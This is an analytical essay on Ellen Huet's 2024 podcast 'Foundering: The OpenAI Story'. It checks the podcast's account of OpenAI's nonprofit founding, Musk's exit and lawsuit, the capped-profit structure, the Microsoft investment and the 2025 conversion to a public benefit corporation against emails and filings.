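# Ellen Huet's "Foundering: The OpenAI Story" on OpenAI's nonprofit origins, capped-profit company and Microsoft deal

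## The 2024 podcast series and the question it asks

*Foundering: The OpenAI Story* is a five-part podcast about OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Bloomberg Technology released it in June 2024 as the fifth season of *Foundering*, a documentary serial that tells one Silicon Valley story each season. Bloomberg reporter Ellen Huet hosts it, as she did the first season, on the office-rental company WeWork. She told the podcaster Ed Zitron, in his *Sam Altman Is Dangerous To Silicon Valley* (2024), that she wanted to cover the company's arc and, in doing so, make "a character study" of Altman.

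OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI means an AI that can handle the whole range of problems a person can. The best systems in OpenAI's first years were nothing like that. The program that beat the world's best player at the board game Go could not play chess. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, an organisation that has no owners to pay and must by law use its assets for its stated purpose. A nonprofit therefore can't offer equity, a share in a company's ownership and so in its gains, which startups normally use to attract investors and staff.

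Altman, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and a small group of researchers and engineers founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Musk, its main funder, left in 2018 after a struggle over control, and Altman later became chief executive. In 2019 OpenAI added a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control, capped what investors could earn from it, and took a billion dollars from Microsoft. A group of senior staff then left to found a competitor, Anthropic. In late 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which gained 100 million active users within two months, according to Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI* (2024). The nonprofit's board fired Altman in November 2023 but agreed to take him back five days later, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

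Huet's story ends in the spring of 2024, before OpenAI restructured. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that its for-profit arm had become a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept oversight of the corporation and a stake worth roughly $130 billion.

The first two episodes came out together on 6 June 2024. Huet's *OpenAI Part 1* (2024), subtitled "The Most Silicon Valley Man Alive", covers Altman's rise and the powerful friends who lent him money and influence. *OpenAI Part 2* (2024), "Ilya Dreams of AGI", is named for Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led OpenAI's research. It follows the nonprofit from its first months through Musk's exit to the formation of the company in 2019 and Microsoft's investment. *OpenAI Part 3* (2024), "Heaven and Hell, Part 1",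 came out a week later and covers the quarrel over safety that produced Anthropic, as well as the hopes and fears that ChatGPT raised. *OpenAI Part 4* (2024), the second half of "Heaven and Hell", followed on 20 June. It contrasts Altman's advocacy of universal basic income (regular cash for everyone, without conditions) with the poverty of his estranged sister, Annie. The last episode, *OpenAI Part 5* (2024), "Beware the Ides of November", came out on 27 June and covers Altman's firing and return. Parts 2, 3 and 5 cover most of the corporate history, and Part 1 explains how Altman got into a position to shape it.

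### Should anyone trust Sam Altman?

Huet says in Part 4 that the key question of the series is "Should we trust this person?", referring to Altman. She puts it to the public, and not only to his investors, because he expects his company's technology to put many people out of work and also promotes basic income as the remedy. He has paid for research on basic income and co-founded Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scans people's eyes so that it can one day distribute such an income. If these plans succeeded, people would depend on him for both the technology and their income.

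Altman had already given his own answer. According to Marketplace's *The making of Sam Altman* (2024), when an interviewer at a Bloomberg conference in the summer of 2023 asked why people should trust him, he replied, "You shouldn't." He added that no single company, and certainly no single person, should have that kind of trust if the technology kept growing more powerful. On the same speaking tour he kept pointing out that the board could fire him. The nonprofit board was supposed to make it unnecessary to trust Altman, so whether people could rely on his assurances depended a good deal on whether the board had real power.

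Near the end of Part 5, Huet concludes that Altman is "slippery", especially with words, because a listener cannot be sure he means what he says. This is a milder charge than others have made. The board had said he was "not consistently candid" with it, and Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to fire him, later said outright that he had lied. Huet can support her claim without proving a lie, by comparing what Altman said with what he did afterwards, and the podcast's many old recordings help her make that comparison.

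Huet's examples vary in strength. The one she calls obvious is Altman's claim that he could be fired. In 2019 he brought Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder and then a new OpenAI director, on stage before the staff and pressed him until Hoffman said he would fire Altman if it came to that. A board later fired Altman, but he was back within days. At Davos in January 2024, he said in his defense that he had accepted that this was how the structure worked, and had begun to think about returning only when some directors called him the next morning. He added that a body able to fire him needed "some accountability too". Huet takes this as Altman withdrawing his promise. But the board gave way to staff and investors who were pressing hard for his return, so the episode is better evidence that the safeguard was weak than that Altman had never meant what he said about it.

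Huet has a stronger case on Altman's openness to questions, though her evidence supports a slightly different conclusion from the one she draws. In 2023 Altman said that people deserved as much time asking questions as they wanted. At Davos, when a Bloomberg journalist asked another OpenAI executive about the week Altman was fired, he cut in to ask whether they really wanted to spend their time on a "soap opera". Huet presents this as a change in attitude, but she also plays tape from the same year as his promise, in which he brushes off Emily Chang of Bloomberg for asking about Musk. He seems to have welcomed questions about the technology and resented questions about himself all along. Huet also cites the conditions he attached to money for his sister, a private matter that has little bearing on OpenAI. Her last example is the complaint of Scarlett Johansson, who declined to lend ChatGPT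 her voice and then heard it released with one very like hers.

Huet gives Altman credit as well as criticism. In their interview, Zitron, who considers Altman a hype man and a "con artist", described him as a more or less non-technical person who had never successfully run a business. Huet replied that this was perhaps not the fairest description. She called Altman incredibly smart and noted that he had trained as an engineer. She thought his special skill was in relationships and deals, in working out exactly who could help him and getting them to do it. Someone who had known him when he was younger described this to her as his superpower. She added that it was a rather good skill for building a very big company, and that OpenAI had obviously been a commercial success so far.

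In the same answer, she said that whether OpenAI was upholding its original mission was "up for debate". She is less cautious at the end of Part 2, where she says that OpenAI often walked back its promises when it was convenient. The two statements are compatible only because OpenAI's promises to publish its work and keep clear of the profit motive are distinct from its mission, which is that AGI should benefit everyone. A company could break those promises in order to serve that mission, and this is OpenAI's defence. A spokesperson told Huet that the mission was the same and the tactics had had to change. Huet doubts this but does not try to settle whether it is true. In Part 5, she attributes the claim that OpenAI is no longer really a nonprofit to "many critics", of whom Musk is the loudest.

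Others have since taken up her question. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* discusses an 18,000-word article in *The New Yorker* on OpenAI's history as it relates to Altman's trustworthiness. The magazine's radio programme, from WNYC Studios, also had an episode called *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*.

### Tape, witnesses and documents

Bloomberg's *New Details About Sam Altman's Past and What They Mean for OpenAI* (2024), an interview with Huet released the day before the series, mentions months of conversations with people who know Altman, including investors, mentors and his sister. But the series mostly uses archive recordings for its central figures. From Part 2 onwards, listeners hear Altman, Musk, Sutskever, Toner and Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei speaking at conferences, on television, at a congressional hearing and on other people's podcasts.

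Recordings like these establish what was said and on what occasion, but not what the speaker meant, and Huet relies heavily on her own interpretation of tone of voice. In 2015, Altman told an audience that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Huet plays this clip in Part 2 as a sign that he was glib about money, and again in Part 3 when she asks whether he truly believed in the danger. She decides that it is hard to tell.

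The named witnesses know different parts of the story. Pieter Abbeel, a researcher at OpenAI in its first two years, saw it begin with about twenty people working on a couch, a bed and a kitchen counter in co-founder Greg Brockman's San Francisco apartment. He had left by the time OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019, so he discusses that decision as an informed outsider. Hoffman knows the Microsoft deal best because he sat on both companies' boards when they made it, which also gives him the most reason to defend it. He calls it naive to assume that a corporation must corrupt a mission. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who used to direct research at an AI institute, explains why Sutskever's bet on ever more data paid off, and he is more believable because he admits he had not expected it to. Ashlee Vance, Huet's colleague and Musk's biographer, says the turmoil inside OpenAI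 "must have been quite drastic" for Musk to lose, but he is inferring this from how Musk usually behaves, not reporting what happened.

Huet relies heavily on unnamed sources to describe life inside the company. One former employee told her that the early staff were doing "random stuff" to see what would happen, and another described an arms race in which everybody wanted to build the first AGI. These remarks convey the mood well, but the more serious claims are harder to weigh. One unnamed source said Altman told a board member that another director wanted Toner out, when that director actually supported her. Listeners cannot judge how close the source was to the conversation or whether a grudge was involved. Huet told Zitron that people with complaints about Altman did not think it was worth the risk to make them publicly, which is a reasonable explanation for the anonymity. OpenAI's spokesperson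 replied that the account differed significantly from Altman's recollection, but the reply does little to settle the dispute. The company did not answer a list of questions about the final episode.

The series draws on fewer documents, but they matter more. The most important is an email Sutskever wrote within months of OpenAI's founding. He says that it will make sense to be less open as the company gets closer to building AI, and that sharing everything helps with recruitment in the meantime. Huet concludes that OpenAI had planned from the beginning not to share its science freely. The email shows that a leading founder was thinking this way very early, but it isn't enough to show that the organisation had a plan.

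### What a character study does with a corporate structure

The series tells the story of the 2019 reorganisation through Altman, presenting it as something he did. In Part 2 he tries to raise money for a nonprofit, fails, and "Frankensteins" a for-profit company together beneath it. This approach has considerable merit, because people chose the structure and some of them had publicly promised something else, which a chart of legal entities would not show. Such a chart also would not explain why a board with full authority to dismiss its chief executive could not make the dismissal last. Understanding that requires knowing about the staff's loyalty, the share sale that was about to make many of them rich, and Microsoft's offer to hire anyone who left, all of which Huet describes in Part 5.

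Huet spends only a few sentences on the new company's structure. She explains that it could raise investment and give its employees equity, that investors' returns were capped, and that the nonprofit's board stayed in control. She does not say how high the cap was or where any money above it would go. Nor does she say what Microsoft received for its $1 billion beyond a close partnership, or who, apart from the board, could hold the nonprofit to its purpose. She mentions that Altman at first took no equity because of "a specific rule" connected with OpenAI's being a nonprofit, but does not say what the rule was. The missing details hardly matter to a portrait of Altman, but they matter a lot to anyone trying to work out whether the structure could restrain him.

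The cost of computing is a rival explanation for the change at OpenAI, though a portrait of one person tends to push it into the background. In a recording from Lex Fridman's podcast, Altman says that OpenAI needed far more capital than it could raise as a nonprofit, and that it had tried and failed to raise it. If he is right, another chief executive might well have ended up with a similar company and a similar investor, whatever that person's character. Huet partly concedes this when she allows that the Microsoft deal may have been the most practical way to continue the mission. But she does not compare OpenAI's finances with those of any other laboratory facing the same bills, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to Altman and how much to the cost of computing. Her colleague Shirin Ghaffary comes closest to a structural explanation. She says in Part 5 that a benevolent company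 that was "kind of a nonprofit and kind of not", with a board free to fire its chief executive at any time, sounded nice but turned out a lot less friendly in practice.

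## The nonprofit founding, the promise of openness and Musk's departure

OpenAI began as an attempt to get ahead of Google. In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the startup accelerator Y Combinator, emailed Musk that humanity was almost certain to develop AI and that someone other than Google should do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology on the world's behalf and the researchers would earn startup-like pay if it worked. The email is in *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong of messages released through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it. Huet describes the lab as an "antidote to Google", and the founders' private messages support that description. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind, Google's AI lab in London, was causing him "extreme mental stress". In Stratechery's *An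 Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman recalled that one founding dinner had become a legend, but that there were many that summer, a good number of them with Musk.

### Researchers, robots and a video game

In Huet's telling, Altman and Musk, the two famous founders, recruited, talked to journalists and dropped in about once a week, while Brockman ran the business side and Sutskever the research. Brockman practically lived at work, which was first his own apartment and then the office where he later held his civil wedding, with Sutskever officiating and a robot hand as ring bearer. The emails suggest that Altman did more from a distance than her account implies. He drafted the governance plan, pushed for a pay rise when he heard that DeepMind was preparing counteroffers, and in 2016 negotiated discounted computing from Microsoft.

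Hoffman, an early donor, says in the episode that the first staff had "no equity upside" and were doing it for humanity. They had no equity in OpenAI, but Brockman wrote in February 2016 that the founding team was getting $275,000 a year plus a small slice of Y Combinator stock. Altman wanted researchers to have a real financial upside that did not depend on what they built. Musk had objected before the launch that this muddied their incentives. Still, there is some support for Hoffman's claim. Brockman's email mentions one researcher to whom Facebook had verbally offered about $1.25 million a year, and Huet notes that Brockman and Sutskever were already rich from earlier companies.

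Huet pokes fun at the gap between what OpenAI was building and what it imagined. It planned a robot butler, trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube and put a lot of effort into bots that played the video game Dota 2. Staff programmed these bots during the day and talked over lunch about saving humanity. She adds, though, that AI researchers generally expected to start with something trivial on the way to something powerful.

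Huet doesn't mention that the Dota work changed the company. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that every experiment on the simplest, one-against-one version of the game took more than a thousand processor cores, and that OpenAI needed ten times as many graphics processors within a month or two. In July he asked for 5,000 graphics processors, up from 600. They would cost only about $18 million over the next year, but he expected the bill to grow exponentially and guessed that AGI would take somewhat less than $10 billion of hardware. OpenAI published both messages in December 2024 in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), where it says it learned from the game how much computing it would need. The Dota bots, which seem remote from the mission in the podcast, therefore led the founders to ask whether a nonprofit could pay for it.

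### The billion-dollar pledge

Huet says that OpenAI started with a billion-dollar commitment from Musk, plus some money from other donors. Musk proposed that figure as the total for the whole lab and guaranteed it, which is slightly different from pledging a billion himself. When OpenAI announced its launch in December 2015, it credited the billion to a group of backers, including Musk, Altman, Brockman and Hoffman, and said it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them in a private email that they needed a much bigger number to avoid "sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and that he would cover whatever nobody else provided.

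Musk paid a small part of his pledge. OpenAI's March 2024 post *OpenAI and Elon Musk* put his donations at under $45 million and everyone else's at over $90 million. Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026) reports that by the time of the trial, the company put his donations at $38 million up to his departure from the board. Musk's side has counted $44 million up to 2020. All three figures are less than a twentieth of a billion dollars. Huet says that the other donors gave "nothing close" to Musk's pledge. Each of them may have given less than he paid, but together they gave about twice as much.

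### How open OpenAI meant to be

Huet quotes Altman telling the journalist Steven Levy, around the time of OpenAI's founding, that its work would "just be open source and usable by everyone". Open source means that anyone may use, change and redistribute the code.

Her first big exception is GPT-2, which OpenAI declined to release in full in February 2019 because it feared misuse. Abbeel attributes the publicity around the decision to "great marketing or caution or combination of both". OpenAI did publish the full model that November, which Huet doesn't mention, but it kept its later, more powerful GPT models closed. Altman also began using the word "open" more loosely. In Munich in 2023 he asked an audience how many would like OpenAI to open-source GPT-6, then told them it wasn't going to. At a venture capital firm he said the company's name meant open technology "made available to everyone".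 Huet fairly objects that Google Search is available to everyone too.

Huet goes further, citing Sutskever's email of January 2016 as evidence that OpenAI always planned to stop being open and kept up the appearance of openness because it helped with recruitment. But she starts reading the email at the sentence about becoming less open, and so leaves out why Sutskever was writing. A correspondent, whose name is redacted in the published version, had warned Musk that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse, and had sent him a blog post on the subject. Sutskever was summarising the post's argument that if AI improves very suddenly (a "hard takeoff") and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He gave this as the reason to become less open later,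 and recruitment as the reason to share in the meantime. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

OpenAI quotes even less of the email in the main text of its March 2024 post, starting at the same sentence as Huet but stopping just before the clause about recruitment.

Other messages are better evidence for Huet's case than the one she used. In June 2015, six months before the launch, Altman told Musk that they would keep discussing what to open-source and what not to. In November he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Altman, like Sutskever, therefore expected limits on openness, and the unqualified public promise he later gave Levy reflects worse on him than anything in Sutskever's email.

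But the founders did not hide their reservations for long. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a fact checker at *Wired*, saying that OpenAI was giving away its research for now but might later hold back something dangerous. Musk approved it. People pretending to be open would be unlikely to tell a national magazine this. The messages also imply that OpenAI would share its work for some years, so Huet's conclusion is too strong. Her conclusion is also hard to reconcile with her earlier remark that OpenAI started rethinking its openness once it had a powerful product.

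The company told her that its mission had stayed the same while its tactics changed, which fits these emails fairly well. The emails can't show whether safety or commercial advantage mattered more when OpenAI became less open. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Anyone may download, run and alter such models, though OpenAI doesn't release the training data. It released two more in October, for screening content, but its strongest models remain closed.

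### Who wanted a for-profit company

Huet presents Musk's break with OpenAI as a fight for control. Musk wanted to be OpenAI's chief executive, own a majority of it and move it under Tesla, his car company. When he couldn't, he left in 2018 "in a huff" and took his money with him. Huet rightly attributes this account of his demands to OpenAI, because Musk was suing the people who gave it. The emails support most of it. They also show that, before the quarrel, both sides had agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company.

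Even before the launch, Musk doubted the nonprofit form and told Altman that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. In July 2017, Brockman told Shivon Zilis, a go-between, that Musk thought a nonprofit might no longer be right, and that Brockman and Sutskever agreed. On 11 August, an OpenAI bot beat the world's best players at one-on-one Dota. Musk wrote that night that this was "the triggering event" for the next step.

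Six weeks of bargaining followed. Musk wanted to be chief executive and to hold between 50 and 60 percent of the equity. He wrote in September that he would "unequivocally have initial control", a phrase OpenAI highlights under a heading about "absolute control". In the same sentence he added that this would change quickly, and he described a board of perhaps sixteen on which he would have a quarter of the influence. Two days later his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation as OpenAI's proposed new home.

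On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman. They told Musk that his terms could leave him with absolute control of AGI, whatever he intended now, and that OpenAI existed to prevent this. They told Altman that they didn't understand why the chief executive's title mattered so much to him, and that his stated reasons had changed. They also credited Altman with holding firm on control when they had been ready to give way. The letter became public only after the podcast. It would have been better evidence for Huet than her anonymous sources, because in it two close colleagues put their doubts to Altman directly, six years before one of them helped to fire him.

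Musk replied within minutes that they should either start something of their own or continue as a nonprofit. He said he would stop paying until they committed to stay, because otherwise he was "a fool" funding their startup. Altman answered that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit, and Zilis reported that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with it. These assurances are the best evidence for Musk's later complaint. But by January 2018 the founders were discussing selling a new cryptocurrency to raise money, an idea Musk rejected. In one email, Brockman told him that they should try their best to remain a nonprofit, that investors were much keener than donors, and that Altman was working on another fundraising structure. Musk himself proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla, but OpenAI says its team didn't want to work there. He resigned as co-chair in February.

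Musk's exit was less abrupt than Huet portrays it. He held a farewell meeting, where OpenAI says he encouraged the staff to find their own way to raise billions of dollars, and Altman was still sending him updates that December. Musk had already withheld money during the 2017 talks, when Hoffman covered salaries, but his side says he continued to give some until 2020.

Huet also says Altman became chief executive soon after Musk left. He took the post in 2019, about a year later, as OpenAI set up its for-profit company. Livingston and Levy, two Y Combinator veterans, say on their podcast *The Social Radars* that his presidency of Y Combinator ended the same year. Huet reports, citing one unnamed source, that Y Combinator's co-founder Paul Graham had lost confidence in Altman and flew in from Britain to ask him to step down. A week before the series came out, Graham wrote on X that Y Combinator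 had not fired Altman and had only asked him to choose between the two jobs.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk first sued in February 2024 and took the case to federal court that August. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), he accused Altman and Brockman of turning to moneymaking behind his back. A court motion by OpenAI (2025) lists four claims: fraud, constructive fraud (which requires no intent to deceive), unjust enrichment, and breach of charitable trust (the misuse of assets given for a charitable purpose). Musk asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and change OpenAI's structure. His side estimated possible damages at hundreds of billions of dollars, which he said should go to OpenAI's nonprofit.

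The other co-founders replied that Musk had known of the plans all along, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The documents support this. Musk wanted a for-profit in 2017, and in March 2019 OpenAI sent him an advance copy of the announcement that it was creating one. His only comment was that the announcement should make clear he had no financial interest in the company. However, the fact that Musk had wanted a for-profit company does not settle whether the others could lawfully build one on donations to a charity.

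The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had kept its founding promises. After a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Their role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict on 18 May 2026 and dismissed his claims. The jurors found that he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, which put him outside the three-year limit, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The verdict form, reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals 134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026), has answers only to the questions about timing. The trial also hurt Altman, since several witnesses had called him dishonest, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted.

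Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. No filing seems to have been reported since. The appeal would be hard to win, because the date the time limit for suing ran out is a question of fact. Gonzalez Rogers said that substantial evidence supported the jury's finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot", Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported.

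## The capped-profit company and the Microsoft deal of 2019

Huet traces OpenAI's need for money to a 2017 Google paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the neural-network design behind ChatGPT and most of its competitors. Before that, Huet says, people had to label each piece of data, marking an email as spam or a scan as cancer. The transformer could learn from messy, unlabelled text. She compares it to a child who no longer needs a tutor with flashcards and learns to read by roaming a library. The best AI would now come from whoever had the most data, as Sutskever had long suspected. Training on more data also required more computing power, which donations could not cover.

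Huet is right about the bill, but she wrongly credits the transformer with removing the need for labels. The original transformer learned translation from about 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences, so every example came with its correct answer. Training a system to predict text removed the need for labels, because the system guesses the next word of a passage and checks the guess against the word that follows. Researchers were already training older designs this way. OpenAI's *Improving language understanding with unsupervised learning* (2018) called the first GPT model "a combination of two existing ideas".

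The paper on that model, *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (2018), tested the two ideas separately. Replacing the transformer with an older design, trained in the same way, lowered the average score by 5.6 points. Keeping the transformer but skipping the training on unlabelled text lowered performance by 14.8%. Huet's mistake has little effect on her story, because combining the two ideas did make it worthwhile to buy far more computing power.

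In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, the company's lawyers say that GPT-3, released in 2020, took over 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier. They also say that GPT-3 cost billions of dollars, which is hard to believe because OpenAI's biggest investor had put in one billion the year before. GPT-3 came after the reorganisation, so the hardware requests that Sutskever sent Musk in 2017 are better evidence of what the founders knew when they decided to reorganise.

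Competitors also had cheaper computing. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, pointed out that many corporate labs belonged to companies with cloud businesses and didn't pay market rates for server time. Researchers were expensive too. OpenAI's tax filings show that it paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016, far above the $275,000 salary in Brockman's email. Kahn wrote that OpenAI felt it needed more money "even with a $1 billion endowment", but OpenAI had received only a small part of that sum.

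In the tape Huet plays, Altman says OpenAI needed some of the benefits of capitalism, "but not too much". He recalls someone telling him that "not enough will happen" if OpenAI is a nonprofit and "too much will happen" if it is a for-profit.

### How the cap worked

In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced its compromise, a "capped-profit" company named OpenAI LP. LP stands for limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners hold a financial stake. The OpenAI nonprofit was the general partner, and its board controlled the company. The investors and employees were the limited partners. Most of OpenAI's staff moved to the company, which employed about 100 people. All investors and employees signed papers accepting that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, its published statement of principles, came before their returns, even if they lost their whole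 stake.

Only a minority of the board's directors could hold stakes in the company at any one time, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including any vote on paying investors. This is probably the "specific rule" that Huet mentions when she explains why Altman took no equity. The rule didn't single him out, since the board had eight members and as many as three could have held stakes.

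Each investor and employee agreed in advance on a maximum return, and anything above it went to the nonprofit. For the first round of investors, the maximum was 100 times what they had put in. If one of them invested $1 million and their share of the profits came to $250 million, they would keep $100 million and the nonprofit would receive the other $150 million. If their share came to only $80 million, they would keep all of it.

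Parts 2, 3 and 5 of the podcast never give the size of the cap, which for the first investors was a hundred times their investment. Someone who hears only that returns "were capped" may well imagine investors settling for a modest profit in a good cause. Very few startup investments return a hundredfold, so the first investors gave up nothing unless OpenAI succeeded on a scale almost no company reaches. OpenAI expected to succeed on that scale, and wrote that if it did, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and staff. The cap was in effect a rule for dividing the proceeds of AGI. If OpenAI became merely a very good business, it would reward its first investors much as any startup does.

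Some people distrusted the arrangement immediately. Nonprofit Quarterly (2019) mocked OpenAI for switching sectors "willy-nilly". Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, asked what would stop OpenAI from sliding further towards profit and how anyone could know that the cap of 100 times wouldn't become 1,000. OpenAI had said it expected lower caps in later rounds, but also that it might update the structure "as the world changes". In 2023 *The Economist* reported a rule change that would make the cap rise.

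### A billion dollars from Microsoft

On 22 July 2019, four months after creating its capped-profit company, OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft was investing $1 billion. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and the two agreed to jointly develop supercomputing technology on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI wrote that the most obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, but that this would change its focus, so it would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them.

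Kahn obtained several details that Huet leaves out. Brockman told him that Microsoft owned a "significant but not majority" stake in the company and had a right to a seat on the nonprofit's board, which it had not used. OpenAI wouldn't disclose Microsoft's cap. Microsoft was not part of the first round, so the 100-times cap did not automatically apply to it. Kahn also noted that OpenAI might pay some of the billion back to Microsoft for cloud computing. Brockman saw no conflict between the deal and OpenAI's founding philosophy, because OpenAI could refuse to license any technology if licensing it would go against the mission.

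Huet says OpenAI was now "in many ways an arm of Microsoft". That goes too far if it means Microsoft was in charge. OpenAI's lawyers insist that Microsoft has never controlled the organisation, and the only board role they mention is a non-voting observer's seat, which Microsoft held for less than a year and gave up in July 2024. But OpenAI did depend on Microsoft, which was its main investor, its only cloud provider and its preferred sales partner. Microsoft could also put pressure on the board without a vote, as its offer to hire OpenAI's staff in November 2023 showed. Huet says the two became entangled "overnight", but Altman had already negotiated discounted computing from Microsoft in 2016.

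Hoffman argues in the episode that it is naive to equate corporations with corruption, because companies serve customers, employ people and exist within societies. Huet calls this "on brand for a billionaire venture capitalist". She also mentions his seats on both companies' boards, which are more useful to know about, but not that his charitable foundation was among OpenAI LP's first investors. Hoffman's defence of companies in general doesn't address the main complaint, which is that OpenAI had promised to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

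### Convenience or necessity

Huet ends Part 2 by saying that OpenAI "often walked back its promises when it was convenient to do so". Just before this, she concedes that the Microsoft deal may have been the most practical way to continue the mission. If it was, "convenient" is a harsh word for it. To decide which description fits, listeners would need to know what OpenAI could have done without the money, and Huet's only source on this is Altman. The episode doesn't say whom he asked for donations or how much they offered.

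The evidence from outside the podcast mostly supports him. OpenAI's computing needs were rising fast, it hadn't received most of the billion dollars it was pledged, and its competitors had rich parent companies. But OpenAI needed billions only because of the goal it had chosen. Its Charter says that to be effective it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". A lab that studied safety on smaller models might have managed on donations, though it would have had less influence over what Google built. Whether the deal was necessary therefore depends on whether OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge, which Huet doesn't examine.

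The need for capital also doesn't excuse everything OpenAI went back on. In March 2019 it said it was focusing "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products" and hoped to work out how to make a return only once it had created safe AGI. By July it had a commercial partner for technology well short of AGI, and by 2023 it was charging for ChatGPT. OpenAI had presented the delay as a hope, so this was not quite a broken promise, but the change supports Huet's charge better than the Sutskever email she relies on, because OpenAI itself published its March and July statements.

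### The end of the cap

OpenAI's next reorganisation tested her judgement again. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure* traces it to the board's removal of Altman in November 2023 and his return. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan for a public benefit corporation and, according to the critics' coalition Not for Private Gain, an entirely separate nonprofit whose charitable work would have no explicit connection to AI safety. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) confirms that the nonprofit would no longer have overseen the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had a say because OpenAI is incorporated there and state law makes her the representative of a charity's beneficiaries, who in this case, her office noted, were "all of humanity".

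OpenAI again said it needed capital. Its lawyers wrote that many potential investors had turned it down because it could not offer them ordinary equity, and that those who did invest had done so on the condition that it change its structure.

On 9 April 2025, when OpenAI's announced plan was still to end the nonprofit's control, charities and labour leaders sent a petition to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. OpenAI dropped the plan on 5 May. Jennings says it did so after prompting from her and Bonta. Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers replied to the petition, telling Bonta it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to eliminate that control. Huet calls Altman slippery with words, and his company's reply is a strong example of such language.

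The reversal also provides evidence that Huet didn't have. OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control and still attracted investors. By June 2026 it was valued at $852 billion, according to *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026). So it didn't need to give up nonprofit control to raise money. It is harder to say whether it needed to give up the cap, because it went through with that part of the plan.

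The for-profit company became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, on 28 October 2025. Its investors now own ordinary shares, with no limit on what they can earn. The OpenAI Foundation held about 26 percent of the company, a stake worth $130 billion. The foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the company's value reaches a set level, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Completes Split into Two Entities*. OpenAI (2025) disclosed that day that Microsoft held about 27 percent, or $135 billion.

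The investor in the earlier example would now keep the whole $250 million, and the nonprofit would depend on the value of its own shares. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, defends the exchange in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). He says that it gives the nonprofit "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", and he announced that the foundation would start with a $25 billion commitment to health and to protecting society from AI's risks. This is a real gain, because under the old rules the nonprofit might have waited many years for investors to reach their caps. But the nonprofit gave up a great deal in the case for which OpenAI had designed the cap. If OpenAI creates orders of magnitude more value than it owed its investors in 2019, the nonprofit will get about a quarter of that value, plus whatever the warrant adds, instead of most of it.

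### What the attorneys general obtained

The two states agreed not to oppose the conversion if certain conditions were met. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit holds Class N stock, which gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be a director of the company. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

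That last rule is narrower than the 2019 rule, which gave the Charter precedence in everything the company did. On matters the newer rule doesn't cover, Delaware law now requires the directors to balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and of the people the company affects.

The nonprofit's control also has weak points. Its board may give up the Class N shares. It must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, but the memorandum gives the state no veto, so the state might have to go to court to block the change. The two boards can have mostly the same members, because the states asked for only two nonprofit directors, including Kolter, who don't serve on the company's board. Directors who serve on both must take yearly training on their duty to the mission from the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

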